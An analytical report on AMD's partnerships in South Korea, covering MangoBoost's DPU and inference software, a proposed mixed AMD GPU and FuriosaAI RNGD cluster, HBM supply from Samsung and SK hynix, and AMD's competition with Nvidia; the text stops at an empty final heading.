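BoostX is an FPGA-based DPU, according to Carahsoft's *MangoBoost Solutions for the Public Sector*. MangoBoost can therefore change the card's circuits after selling it, for example to support a new network protocol. But an FPGA usually costs more and uses more power than a chip with the same circuits permanently built in.

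The FPGAs come from AMD. MangoBoost's card with two 200-gigabit connections uses the VP1502, and its card with one 400-gigabit connection uses the VP1202, according to AMD (2025). If the Seoul cluster uses these cards, RNGD will be its only major processor not from AMD. AMD earns money from each BoostX card, which makes it easier to promote a product that competes with its own Pensando DPUs.

### A packet's route through the server

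Suppose a user returns to a long conversation, and the server has to fetch the KV cache from a separate storage server. The storage server's solid-state drives use a set of commands called NVMe. To send NVMe data over an ordinary network, the storage server wraps it in TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses, and splits it into packets. In a server with an ordinary network card, each packet takes this route:

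1. The network card receives the packet and writes it into the CPU's memory.
2. The CPU runs the TCP software, which puts the packets in order and asks for any missing ones again.
3. The CPU's storage software removes the wrapping and assembles the original data.
4. ROCm copies the data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's.

At 800 gigabits a second and 1,500 bytes per packet, the CPU has to handle about 67 million packets a second. The data also crosses the server's internal connections twice, once to reach the CPU's memory and once to reach the GPU.

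With a DPU, circuits on the card do the second and third steps. The card then writes the data directly into the GPU's memory through a PCIe switch, bypassing the CPU's memory. The CPU only sets up the transfer. It gets the address of a block of GPU memory from AMD's GPU driver, locks the block in place and passes the address to the DPU. The DPU appears to the server as an ordinary NVMe drive, so storage systems can use it without software changes, according to MangoBoost's *StorageBoost NTI Solution Brief*.

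A DPU in the storage server can relieve that server's CPU in the same way. Kesar's drive enclosure has no CPU or memory of its own and uses a DPU to connect its drives to the network, according to a MangoBoost manager cited in 김 (2026), *"서버 구축부터 추론까지"…망고부스트, AI 풀스택 생태계 확장*.

*Accelerating GPU Server Access to Network-Attached Disaggregated Storage using Data Processing Unit* (Nurvitadhi and Carlson, 2024) compares the two routes in a server with four of AMD's MI300X GPUs and 64-core EPYC processors. Both setups had 800 gigabits a second of network capacity. With the DPUs, data moved 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast, the delay fell by 25%, and the transfers used 22 to 36 fewer CPU cores. In a training program that keeps part of a model on remote drives, the DPUs made storage throughput 1.7 times as high and saved 25 cores.

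Nurvitadhi works for MangoBoost and Carlson for AMD, and they ran the test on MangoBoost's own machines. Their baseline was also fairly weak, since the CPU did all the TCP and storage processing in software. A DPU will save less in a data center whose network cards already use RDMA. Even so, 25 or more free cores are valuable in a server that also runs AI agents, which need the CPU to run searches and programs.

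The DPU in the Seoul cluster could also carry KV caches from the GPUs to the RNGD cards. The AI server version of BoostX supports RDMA over Ethernet at up to 400 gigabits a second, the speed of the faster link in the earlier worked example.

But the direct route that Nurvitadhi and Carlson describe relies on AMD's driver to supply the GPU's address. To write into RNGD's memory, the DPU would need RNGD's address from FuriosaAI's driver, and software would have to rearrange the cache into the layout that RNGD expects. MangoBoost and FuriosaAI may have started this work after their January agreement, but they have not published any results.

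### MangoBoost's results on AMD GPUs

MangoBoost has better evidence for its software than for its DPU in AI inference. Most of the evidence comes from the MLPerf benchmarks. MLPerf's "offline" test makes all requests available at the start, while its "server" test sends them at irregular times and requires answers within set time limits.

| Test | AMD hardware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
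| MLPerf Inference 5.0 (April 2025) | 32 MI300X in four servers | Llama 2 70B | 103,182 tokens a second offline, 93,039 in the server test |
| MLPerf Inference 5.1 (September 2025) | MI300X and MI325X together | Llama 2 70B | 94% scaling efficiency |
| MLPerf Inference 6.0 (2026), with Dell | MI300X, MI325X and MI355X together | Llama 2 70B | 151,843 offline, 141,521 in the server test |
| MangoBoost's own test (July 2026) | MI355X, number not given | GLM-5 and 5.1, 8-bit | Up to 1.25 times the output of Nvidia's B300 |
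| MangoBoost's own test (October 2026) | MI355X, number not given | GLM-5.3 | 2.8 times the output of vLLM and SGLang on the same GPU |

According to MangoBoost, the first result was about a quarter higher than the previous best, 82,749 tokens a second from 32 Nvidia H100s. Some of that lead comes from the GPU, because the MI300X has more and faster memory than the H100. The test still shows that LLMBoost can spread work efficiently over several AMD servers.

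The mixed entries are more relevant to Seoul. For the 5.1 round, MangoBoost combined two generations of AMD GPUs, which IT Brief UK describes as a first for MLPerf. For the 6.0 round, it used three generations, with the MI355X in Dell's laboratory in the United States and the older GPUs in South Korea. If there was one eight-GPU server of each type, the mixed system reached roughly 91% of the combined speed of the three types tested separately, which is about 156,000 tokens a second in the server test. The estimate is rough because the separate figures come from different rounds of MLPerf.

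The system almost certainly sent each request to a single location, because moving a KV cache across the Pacific would take too long. The result is therefore good evidence that LLMBoost can distribute requests among chips of very different speeds, but not that two chips can work on the same request. All three GPUs also run on ROCm, which RNGD does not use.

MangoBoost gives less detail about its own tests. MangoBoost (2026) states that the output of the MI355X was up to 1.25 times that of Nvidia's B300 under the same latency limits, and that response time fell from 142 seconds to 28. It also reports that the MI300X had 5.8 times the throughput of the H100 with the DeepSeek-R1 model, at about a seventh of the cost. The announcement mentions "unofficial" runs of InferenceX, another AI benchmark, but omits the number of GPUs on each side, which a buyer would need to repeat the comparison.

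The October figures come from Kwon Dong-up, MangoBoost's chief technology officer. Kwon said that with GLM-5.3, LLMBoost also cut latency to less than a quarter of that of the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. *망고부스트의 야심 "독자 설계 하드웨어로 AI 추론 서비스까지"* (최, 2026) reports that LLMBoost produced 2.6 times as many tokens with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such large gains on the same GPU suggest that the open-source programs were poorly tuned for these new models. LLMBoost's lead may shrink as AMD and others improve those programs.

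MangoBoost achieved its inference results through software alone and expects further savings once it adds its own hardware, according to 한 (2026), in *AMD가 찜한 망고부스트…'AI 팩토리' 앞세워 추론 시장 승부수*. It used its DPUs in an MLPerf training test with 32 MI300X GPUs, described in Evertiq's *MangoBoost sets new benchmark for multi-node LLM training on AMD GPUs* (2025). Training loads the network heavily, so the result suggests that the DPUs work reliably with AMD GPUs. The Seoul cluster could provide the first public measurement of how much BoostX helps in inference.

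### The Gangnam facility

MangoBoost is building a 1-megawatt "AI factory" near Dosan Park in Gangnam, a business district in southern Seoul. It rents space and equipment in an existing data center, which is much quicker than building one. It is installing several hundred AMD GPUs in stages, and some were already serving customers in October 2026. MangoBoost expects to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

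One megawatt is enough for about 500 GPUs if each uses around 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Ten RNGD servers, with 80 cards in total, would add 30 kilowatts, so the site could hold a useful test system without taking much power from the GPUs. The facility should be complete just before the cluster is due, but if the partners choose the site, a delay in Gangnam could delay the cluster too.

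The facility runs Mango Inference, a service that lets companies use open-weight AI models and pay by the token. MangoBoost launched the paid service on 12 October after a month of tests in South Korea, Japan, the United States and Singapore. It also rents GPUs abroad to run the service. Kwon said the service's prices were at least 20% below those of leading competitors.

These customers could make Gangnam a better test site than the public institutes in AMD Korea's August plan. Mango Inference could send a small share of its real requests to the mixed system and compare the results with those from its ordinary GPU servers. MangoBoost would have to protect its customers from failures, such as by resending a request to the GPUs if the RNGD cards take too long.

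MangoBoost wants to expand later to 5 megawatts and then to 100. It has built neither and is still preparing to raise its third round of funding. Its announced "Mango AI Factory" design combines Instinct GPUs with BoostX and does not include FuriosaAI's RNGD. MangoBoost can use that design to expand with AMD's GPUs even if the mixed cluster fails, so FuriosaAI needs the cluster to succeed more than its partners do.

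### From a model to a chip

A language model needs several layers of software to run on a chip. Developers usually write the model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations like "multiply these two arrays". A compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip. For the most common operations, it can also use libraries of small programs that engineers have already tuned for that chip. A runtime and a driver then load the instructions, reserve memory and start the computation.

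A serving program sits above these layers. It accepts users' requests, groups them into batches and keeps track of their KV caches. In a data center, a scheduler assigns each job or request to a machine.

| Layer | AMD Instinct GPU | FuriosaAI RNGD |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Compiler and libraries | ROCm | FuriosaAI's own |
| Runtime and driver | ROCm | FuriosaAI's own |
| Serving program | vLLM, SGLang or LLMBoost | Furiosa-LLM |
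| Scheduler | Backend.AI or similar | Backend.AI or similar |

Improving any layer of the software can make the same chip faster. For its entry in MLPerf Inference 5.1, AMD adjusted vLLM's settings and request scheduling, as well as the libraries that multiply matrices.

ROCm provides the middle layers of software for AMD's GPUs. It includes compilers for C++ and Fortran, a debugger, math libraries, and software for exchanging data between GPUs. Programmers write GPU code in HIP, a language close to Nvidia's CUDA, and a tool called Hipify automatically converts much existing CUDA code. AMD released the first version in 2016 for scientific computing and began focusing on AI in 2019, according to Nurvitadhi and Carlson.

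ROCm is open source, so FuriosaAI may read and change it, but its compilers produce instructions for AMD's GPUs, which RNGD cannot run. A GPU also schedules tasks as it runs, while FuriosaAI's compiler plans them in advance. A HIP program contains no such plan, so a translator would have to work out what the program is meant to do and then create the plan from scratch.

AMD has to update ROCm to support even its own new GPUs. Version 5.0 brought full support for the MI200 series in 2022, and version 6.1 brought support for the MI300 series in 2024. To add RNGD to ROCm, FuriosaAI would have to write a compiler target, libraries and a driver, although its own software already includes equivalents of all three.

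The Korean chip designers asked Su in October to let them take part in ROCm, but they could benefit from this only indirectly. They could help set a shared format for KV caches, or a standard way for AMD's software to move data to another company's chip. Improvements to PyTorch and vLLM would also help both sides, since AMD owns neither project.

### Two ways to join the software

The partners could use one framework and one serving program for both chips, with a separate back end to translate general instructions into work for each chip. Chip companies can add back ends to PyTorch and vLLM without rewriting the rest of either program. vLLM would then manage the GPUs and the RNGD cards as parts of one system. It could run prefill on a GPU, send the cache to an RNGD card and continue the answer there.

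This approach gives the partners the most freedom in dividing the work, but it requires a lot of engineering. FuriosaAI's back end would have to support every operation that vLLM assigns to it and keep up with vLLM's frequent changes. The program would also have to account for differences in how the two chips store caches. A fault in one back end could stop requests on both kinds of chip.

Alternatively, the partners could leave each company's software unchanged and add a scheduler on top. The GPUs would run vLLM or LLMBoost, the RNGD cards would run Furiosa-LLM, and the scheduler would send each request to either the GPUs or the cards. Both serving programs would only need to accept requests in the same format, and many such programs already use the one OpenAI introduced for its own models. Each company could update its software separately, and the GPUs would keep working if the RNGD cards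 failed.

A scheduler is limited because it normally sends a whole request to one kind of chip. To split prefill from decode, the two serving programs must also follow the same rules for passing on a half-finished request: where the cache is, what number format it uses and which token to continue from. Cerebras and AMD have shown that two very different chips can work this way in a system customers can use. But they had to connect only one pair of designs, while the South Korean government wants a model that several NPU companies can use.

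The partners will probably begin with a scheduler, since they have only about five months from the signing to spring. MangoBoost already distributes requests across different AMD GPUs, and AMD's GPUs and RNGD each have working software. Such a system could handle real tasks by spring and would satisfy the announcement's wording. It would save less than a good prefill/decode split if each chip is much better at one stage, so a successful first demonstration could still leave the harder engineering undone.

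### Where the other Korean companies fit in

Five other companies from the October roundtable make software or run services that the cluster could use. None is a party to the November MOU.

Moreh works on the compiler, libraries and serving software for AMD's GPUs. In 2023, it used a cluster owned by the telecom company KT to train a Korean language model with 221 billion parameters on 1,200 of AMD's MI250 GPUs, far more than a test cluster would use. AMD and KT both invested in Moreh's $22 million funding round that year. Moreh has also split work between different kinds of chips, using Tenstorrent's NPUs for prefill alongside GPUs. Some of its products overlap with MangoBoost's LLMBoost, which may explain why MangoBoost alone has the software role in Seoul.

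Lablup provides the scheduler, Backend.AI, which can manage both AMD GPUs and RNGD cards. Lablup and FuriosaAI could repeat their August 2026 test with Instinct GPUs. This would be an easy first step for the cluster because most of the software already exists.

**Nota AI**'s NetsPresso software makes the model smaller before it reaches the compiler, for example by storing weights with fewer bits or removing parts that contribute little to the answer. This matters more in a mixed system because the two chips differ in how well they handle each number format. The MI355X can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while on RNGD 4-bit weights save memory but do not speed up the arithmetic. Engineers might choose a different version of the model for each chip, but one version's KV cache may not suit the other. Users would then get worse answers after a hand-off, even though both versions work well separately.

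Upstage could supply the model, Solar, which already runs on RNGD for the web portal Daum. AMD invested in Upstage in August 2025 as part of a $45 million funding round. In October, Su named Upstage and MangoBoost as partners but did not describe a contract or a result, according to 권. Solar would be a sensible choice for the cluster's first comparison because FuriosaAI's engineers have already adapted it to RNGD, the less familiar of the two chips, and know how it behaves under real traffic.

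**Elice Group** sells cloud computing and builds small, portable data centers. It could rent a finished system to customers who want AI computing without dealing with the chips. They would judge the mixed system by price and reliability rather than by which chips it uses. Elice can do little for the cluster until the other layers work.

The ministry's subsidies for complete Korean AI systems, due to start in 2027, could pay some of these companies to join. Neither the ministry nor AMD has announced a role for the companies in the cluster.

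### Testing the cluster against GPUs alone

Adding RNGD servers to a group of GPUs will almost always increase total token output because there are more chips, so the partners need to compare systems that use the same power or cost the same. Suppose a GPU server produces 20,000 tokens a second and draws 12.5 kilowatts, or 1.6 tokens per joule. An RNGD server that draws 3 kilowatts improves the system's efficiency only if it adds more than 4,800 tokens a second, either by producing them itself or by freeing the GPUs to do more.

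The GPU-only system should run the same model, give answers of the same quality and use software that is just as well tuned. If LLMBoost really produces 2.8 times as many tokens as vLLM on an MI355X, a mixed cluster with LLMBoost could beat a GPU-only system with vLLM even if the RNGD cards contributed nothing. MangoBoost should run LLMBoost on both systems, and split prefill from decode among the GPUs if that makes them faster.

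The partners should also test a system in which GPUs and RNGD chips run side by side but each request stays on one kind of chip. If it does as well as a system that passes caches between them, a customer can buy separate GPU and RNGD servers and avoid the extra engineering.

Load will strongly affect the result. A server with eight MI355X GPUs produced 100,282 tokens a second in MLPerf's server test with Llama 2 70B. At AMD's rating of 1,400 watts per GPU, that is about 9 tokens per joule, counting only the GPUs. An RNGD card would need to produce about 1,600 tokens a second at 180 watts to match it. Kim and colleagues measured 1,293 tokens a second on RNGD with 32 simultaneous requests, using a model with only a tenth as many weights. RNGD is therefore very unlikely to produce more tokens per joule than a new GPU when the GPU can serve large batches and calculate with 4-bit numbers.

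RNGD has a better chance when each user needs a fast answer and batches are small. Memory speed matters most in those conditions, and RNGD has about 8.3 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per rated watt, compared with 5.7 for the MI355X. If both chips read the same number of bytes per token, RNGD could in theory generate nearly 50% more tokens for the same energy. Network transfers, idle time or a less efficient server could easily erase much of that advantage. The partners should publish results for a range of loads, because a single figure would depend mostly on which load they picked.

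Latency results should include the wait for the first token and the time between later tokens, both for a typical request and for the slowest 1%. A hand-off might work well for most users but leave a few waiting several seconds while a cache crosses a busy network. Energy figures should come from meters that cover whole racks, including CPUs, DPUs and network switches. If BoostX frees CPU cores, a meter on the accelerators alone would not record the saving.

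Cost is the hardest to compare, because AMD and FuriosaAI may supply chips to the test cluster free or at a discount. The partners could use the prices an ordinary customer would pay and list the engineers' hours separately. Many hours would be acceptable if the next customer could reuse the software without repeating the work. A second team could check this by installing the same system at another site, ideally with a different model.

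MangoBoost has taken part in two MLPerf entries with mixed AMD GPUs, so it knows how to produce figures that others can check. MLPerf also lets companies submit power measurements along with speed. An entry that included RNGD and a matching GPU-only system would give buyers much firmer evidence than a demonstration in Gangnam.

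## Memory and manufacturing: Samsung and SK hynix

AMD could make very few Instinct GPUs without Korean memory, though it could lose every Korean NPU partner and still sell as many as before. *Samsung, AMD expand AI chip ties* (Poddar, 2026) reports that SK hynix had 57% of the HBM market in March 2026 and Samsung had 22%. The American company Micron makes most of the rest. Su said in Taipei on 6 October, the day before the Seoul talks, that AMD would substantially increase its chip supply in 2027 (AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says*, 2026).

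### How HBM is built and attached

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM chips, the same basic kind of memory used in PCs. The manufacturer thins the chips, makes thousands of tiny holes through each one and fills the holes with metal to carry signals up and down the stack. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias. The bottom chip, called the base die, has the circuits that pass data between the stack and the GPU.

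At a Seoul trade fair in October, SK hynix showed its current version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has 12 layers and holds 36 gigabytes (권, 2026, *SK하닉 'HBM' 보는 삼성 사장…에이직랜드의 TSMC 발언도 경청*).

A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the GPU's processor dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring. For the MI455X, AMD uses TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging technology. The stacks have to be this close because an ordinary circuit board has no room for enough wires. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, while a module of DDR5, the usual memory in servers, has 64. AMD's white paper on the MI455X says its newest EPYC CPU can read 16 channels of DDR5 at up to 1.6 terabytes a second. A single HBM4 stack on the GPU delivers about 1.9 terabytes a second.

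Packaging is also risky because a plant can rarely replace a faulty stack after attaching it. If each attachment worked 99% of the time, all the stacks on a 12-stack GPU would work in only 89% of finished packages. The rest might contain expensive processor dies that can't be used at full capacity. Manufacturers do not publish their real success rates.

### Memory in the MI455X and Helios

The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, which hold 432 gigabytes and deliver 23.3 terabytes a second. Its predecessor, the MI355X, has eight stacks of the older HBM3E, which hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 8 terabytes a second. The MI455X is faster because it has three times as many memory connections, with one and a half times as many stacks and twice as many connections per stack. Bandwidth rises by a factor of only 2.9 because each connection carries slightly less data than before, about 7.6 gigabits a second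 instead of 7.8.

Samsung (2026) rates its HBM4 at up to 13 gigabits a second per connection, so AMD is using it at well under two-thirds of its top speed. This could help AMD in a shortage, since a buyer that needs less speed can usually accept more of a supplier's output.

Memory limits the MI455X more than it limited the MI355X, because AMD increased computing speed by more than bandwidth. Peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic quadrupled to about 20 quadrillion operations a second, so the chip can do about 860 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, up from about 630. To use this capacity in decode, the GPU has to serve many users at once and hold all their KV caches. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model and prompts of 10,000 tokens, one MI455X could hold the weights and about 110 caches.

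A Helios rack has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and one CPU. The table shows the rack's total HBM4, assuming every stack has 12 layers of memory.

| | GPUs | HBM4 stacks | DRAM chips in the stacks | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MI455X | 1 | 12 | 144 | 432 GB |
| One Helios tray | 4 | 48 | 576 | 1.7 TB |
| One Helios rack | 72 | 864 | 10,368 | 31.1 TB |
| One gigawatt of racks | About 294,000 | About 3.5 million | About 42 million | About 127,000 TB |

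The last row depends on how much power a rack draws. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports close to 245 kilowatts, though an AMD specification would be a stronger source. At that figure, a gigawatt could run about 4,080 racks, which at 864 stacks each would hold about 3.5 million stacks. If cooling and other overheads took a sixth of the gigawatt, the total would fall to about 2.9 million.

At the same rate, AMD's six-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI would require between 18 million and 21 million stacks, although the later gigawatts will probably use newer GPUs with different memory.

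Each rack also needs ordinary server memory. AMD fits every CPU in Helios with 16 DDR5 modules of 64 gigabytes, or 288 modules and about 18 terabytes per rack. A shortage of DDR5 could delay a rack that already has all its GPUs.

AMD puts more HBM on each GPU than Nvidia does. The first version of Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and up to 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The extra capacity is a good selling point for customers with very large models, but AMD can make only two GPUs with the memory Nvidia needs for three.

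HBM4 could also end the lead that FuriosaAI's RNGD has over AMD's GPUs in memory bandwidth per watt. AlgeriaTech reports that an MI455X draws more than 2 kilowatts, and it beats RNGD on this measure unless it draws more than 2.8. A whole Helios rack provides about 6.8 gigabytes a second per watt, compared with 4 for an RNGD server. FuriosaAI could still compete on price, or sell to customers who cannot install a liquid-cooled, 245-kilowatt rack. Its next chip will probably need newer HBM to regain the lead in bandwidth per watt, and FuriosaAI would then compete with AMD for the same scarce memory.

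### Why memory is scarce

Demand for HBM far exceeds production, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). Worldwide chip sales in August 2026 were 144% higher than a year earlier. AMD has to compete for memory with Nvidia, a much larger buyer.

HBM and DDR5 both start as DRAM wafers, so every wafer that Samsung or SK hynix moves to HBM leaves less memory for phones, servers and PCs. AMD sells processors for servers and PCs. HBM also takes up more silicon per gigabyte than DDR5, partly because its vertical wires need space.

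HBM4 is still new as well. Samsung began mass-production shipments in February 2026, and SK hynix also started volume supply this year, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성·SK, SEDEX서 차세대 HBM 격돌…AI칩·소부장도 총출동*. TSMC makes SK hynix's base dies using its advanced processes, while Samsung uses its own 4-nanometer process. An MI455X with SK hynix memory therefore relies on TSMC for its processor dies, base dies and final packaging. More memory from Korea would not help AMD if TSMC had no capacity to attach it, which is one reason Su stopped in Taiwan first.

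New factories will take years to relieve the shortage. Samsung plans to start the first production line at its site in Yongin, south of Seoul, in October 2029, as part of a project costing about 360 trillion won. SK hynix is expanding in Yongin and Indiana. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects demand for AI memory to stay high, according to *곽노정 SK하이닉스 "HBM 이어 차세대 메모리…AI 시장 지배력 지킬 것"* (권, 2026).

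Both companies have reason to be careful, though, because a memory maker that builds a factory at the peak of a boom may have to sell its output in a slump. The main index of American-listed chip stocks fell by about a third in August 2026 as investors doubted that the boom would last, and Samsung and SK hynix shares were still about 30% below their July highs in early October. Su said AMD had asked its memory suppliers to expand as quickly as possible, 권 reported. The suppliers will be more willing to expand if AMD commits to buying the extra memory.

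AMD is also working with its customers to make better use of the memory they have. But customers may well use any savings to run larger models or serve more people, so AMD could still need as many stacks.

### The March agreement with Samsung

Su and Jun Young-hyun, Samsung Electronics' vice-chairman and chief executive, signed an MOU on 18 March 2026 at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. It covers three areas:

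- **HBM4.** The companies will "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X.
- **Server memory.** They will work together on DDR5 for AMD's new EPYC CPUs, code-named Venice, and for Helios.
- **Contract manufacturing.** They will discuss whether Samsung could make future AMD processors in its foundry.

The HBM4 part is the most substantial because it continues existing business. Samsung was already the main supplier of HBM3E for the MI350X and MI355X, and was making HBM4 in volume when it signed. But "align on" is vague, and Samsung's announcement gives no quantities, prices or delivery dates. The companies may have put these terms in separate supply contracts, which chip companies usually keep private.

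Linking memory to manufacturing benefits both companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products*, AMD wants enough memory for its new processors for as long as it sells them, and Samsung gets a chance to win a major CPU and GPU designer as a foundry customer. Jun promoted Samsung as a "turnkey" supplier that can provide the memory, make the processor and package them together.

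The word "primary" also allows for other suppliers. Su said in October that AMD was getting excellent support with HBM4 from both Samsung and SK hynix, 권 reported. Buying from both gives AMD the usual benefits of a second supplier, although buyers have less bargaining power in a shortage.

### The meetings with Kwak and Jun

Su did not meet SK hynix during her March visit, so her meeting with Kwak on 7 October was reportedly their first in South Korea, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026). Neither company announced a new agreement afterwards. The meeting may still have been important to AMD, because Samsung alone may not be able to supply enough memory for a rapid increase in GPU sales. SK hynix is the largest HBM maker, but much of its output goes to Nvidia.

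Su then spent three hours and 16 minutes at Samsung, including dinner with Jun and other executives. Jack Huynh and Joseph Macri, a chief technology officer at AMD, came with her. Samsung's side included Kim Jae-june, who handles strategy and marketing for memory, and Cho Sang-yeon, who runs the chip division's American business. Su had said on arrival that they would discuss a "broader partnership", but afterwards she described the relationship only in general terms.

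The guest list suggests that memory was the main subject. 권 and 황 reported that Han Jin-man, the head of Samsung's foundry business, and Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's chairman, missed the dinner. Executives could discuss manufacturing without Han, but they would be unlikely to settle a large order.

Robotics may also have come up, because AMD had recently agreed to pay about $8.2 billion for World Labs, a start-up led by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li that develops AI models of three-dimensional spaces. Asked about working with Samsung on physical AI, Su said only that the companies would cooperate in many areas.

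Five days later, at the OCP Global Summit in the United States, Samsung and AMD demonstrated one result of their work on server memory, a system that lets several servers share Samsung memory over CXL (Nam, 2026, *Samsung showcases next-generation AI memory at OCP, highlights AMD partnership*).

### Planning three to five years ahead

Su told reporters in Seoul that AMD and its suppliers had to plan for the next three to five years, not just one or two. She said AMD's HBM partnerships would last for several generations and that the company had no choice but to rely on the Korean supply chain.

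This is roughly how long it takes to add a factory or bring in a new kind of memory. A plan made in October 2026 would cover the opening of Samsung's Yongin line three years later. AMD's engineers also have to choose a GPU's memory long before the GPU goes on sale, because the choice affects the chip's wiring, size and cooling. By June 2026, Samsung and SK hynix had both sent customers samples of HBM4E, the next version of high-bandwidth memory, and they plan to mass-produce it in 2027.

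Later designs may require the companies to work even more closely. Samsung is developing zHBM, which would sit on top of the processor instead of beside it, and aims for four to eight times HBM4E's performance per GPU. The shorter distance would save energy, but the memory could trap the processor's heat, so the memory and processor designers would have to solve the cooling problem together. Samsung has shown zHBM only as a mock-up, so AMD cannot yet count on it for a product. SK hynix is working on high-bandwidth flash, which it hopes will have about ten times the capacity of same-generation HBM at half the bandwidth. An Hyun, SK hynix's head of development, said it could store KV caches that do not fit in HBM.

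AMD also plans to invest "tens of billions", according to a MarketWatch headline quoting Su, though the article does not explain what the money would buy. 金融界's *AMD苏姿丰在首尔称三星SK海力士至关重要 拟投资数百亿美元* (2026) describes it as tens of billions of dollars for AMD's global supply chain, so South Korea would receive only part of it. Su had already pledged $10 billion for Taiwan in the spring, and said there on 6 October that AMD would increase its investment, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026).

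Even $20 billion would be more than AMD's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which 권 gives as $13.4 billion. AMD would presumably spend the money over several years, and "investment" could include advance payments for memory it would have bought anyway. Such payments would still help Samsung and SK hynix by shifting some of the risk of building a new factory to AMD. Su did not give a schedule or a Korean share, so the remark can't be used to estimate how much either company will receive.

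### Could Samsung make AMD's processors?

Asked about Samsung's foundry on 7 October, Su said AMD was still looking at opportunities there and in other areas. Her answer went no further than the March MOU. Samsung hopes to turn its memory sales to AMD into foundry orders, according to a Chosun Biz report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*.

The most specific prediction comes from Son In-jun, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities. At a seminar the day before Su's meetings, Son listed AMD among the expected customers for Samsung's 2-nanometer process, with gaming GPUs and laptop and server CPUs all expected in the first half of 2028. Son argued that TSMC was struggling to meet demand for its most advanced processes, which would lead some customers to look elsewhere.

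That is one analyst's forecast. 권 and 황, who reported it, add that AMD has not confirmed it will use Samsung's foundry. In early November, 권 still described such work only as a possibility the companies were exploring.

The reasoning behind the forecast is sound, however. AMD makes the MI455X's main processor dies on TSMC's 2-nanometer process and most of its other dies on a 3-nanometer one. If Samsung took over some of the gaming and laptop chips, AMD could use more of its TSMC capacity for Instinct GPUs and would have a source of some processors outside Taiwan. Samsung might also favor a foundry customer during a memory shortage, although neither company has said that Samsung made this a condition.

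Moving a chip to Samsung would be expensive. Each foundry has its own transistors and design rules, so AMD's engineers would have to redo much of the physical design. AMD would also need to know how many working chips Samsung could get from each wafer. This work usually takes years. To sell Samsung-made processors in the first half of 2028, AMD would probably have to be preparing them already, and it could do so without announcing it.

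Son's list does not include AMD's Instinct AI accelerators. Even if he is right about every product on it, TSMC would still make the Instinct GPUs, and AMD would still need 12 stacks of memory for each MI455X.

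## AMD and Nvidia compete for Korean partners

Nvidia buys memory from the same Korean companies as AMD and has far more money to spend. It also had plans for many GPUs in South Korea months before Su's first official visit, so AMD came to the October talks as the challenger there too.

### The size of the gap

The two companies' latest quarters ended about a month apart. The AMD figures come from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Most of the Nvidia figures come from the results it published on 17 November. Nvidia's forecast comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing.

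| | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | Late September 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
| Revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-center revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| One-year growth in data-center revenue | 97% | 110% |
| Gross margin | 54% | 74.8% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | About $17 billion | About $130 billion |

Nvidia's data-center revenue was 12.6 times AMD's. The gap in accelerator revenue is probably wider, because AMD's figure includes large sales of EPYC CPUs. Nvidia also sells CPUs and network equipment, but mostly as part of systems built around its GPUs.

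AMD is growing quickly but isn't clearly catching up with Nvidia. Nvidia's data-center business grew faster over the year. In the latest quarter AMD's data-center business grew by 27% and Nvidia's by 21%, but Nvidia's increase was $18.6 billion, more than the total revenue AMD expects in the next quarter. AMD told analysts that it expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that server CPU revenue could double, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

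Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is so high that the company could cut prices sharply and still make money. AMD would find such cuts hard to match. Nvidia also spent $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration in the quarter, about twice what AMD appears to have spent, based on its results. AMD therefore has good reason to let other companies supply some of the chips and software that a complete AI system needs.

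### How open AMD's systems are

AMD presents this strategy as open. ROCm is open source. According to AMD, Helios connects the GPUs inside a rack through UALink, a published standard that AMD and other companies developed as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink, and connects the racks through standard Ethernet. AMD also says it is working with OpenAI on Triton, a language for writing GPU programs that can run on both AMD and Nvidia chips. A customer with programs in Triton has less to rewrite when it moves from Nvidia to AMD.

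In principle, a Korean company could design an NPU with a UALink connection and put it in a rack beside AMD's GPUs. FuriosaAI would need a new chip to do this, because its RNGD connects through PCIe. A shared connection would not solve the software problem, since the two chips would still need a common way to store a KV cache.

Since May 2025, Nvidia has also offered NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own CPUs or accelerators to its systems. Amazon plans to use it with a future version of its Trainium AI chip. Nvidia controls the terms of NVLink Fusion, while a group of companies manages UALink. A small chip designer might still accept Nvidia's terms because many more data centers already use Nvidia's equipment.

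Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open AI models, secwatch.observer reports. If the deal goes through, AMD's main competitor will own the site where many developers get the models they run on AMD's GPUs. Nvidia would have little to gain from driving those developers away, since the site's value comes from nearly everyone using it. But AMD's proposed library of Korean models could become more important if Nvidia began to favor its own chips on Hugging Face.

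### Why AMD would help sell an NPU

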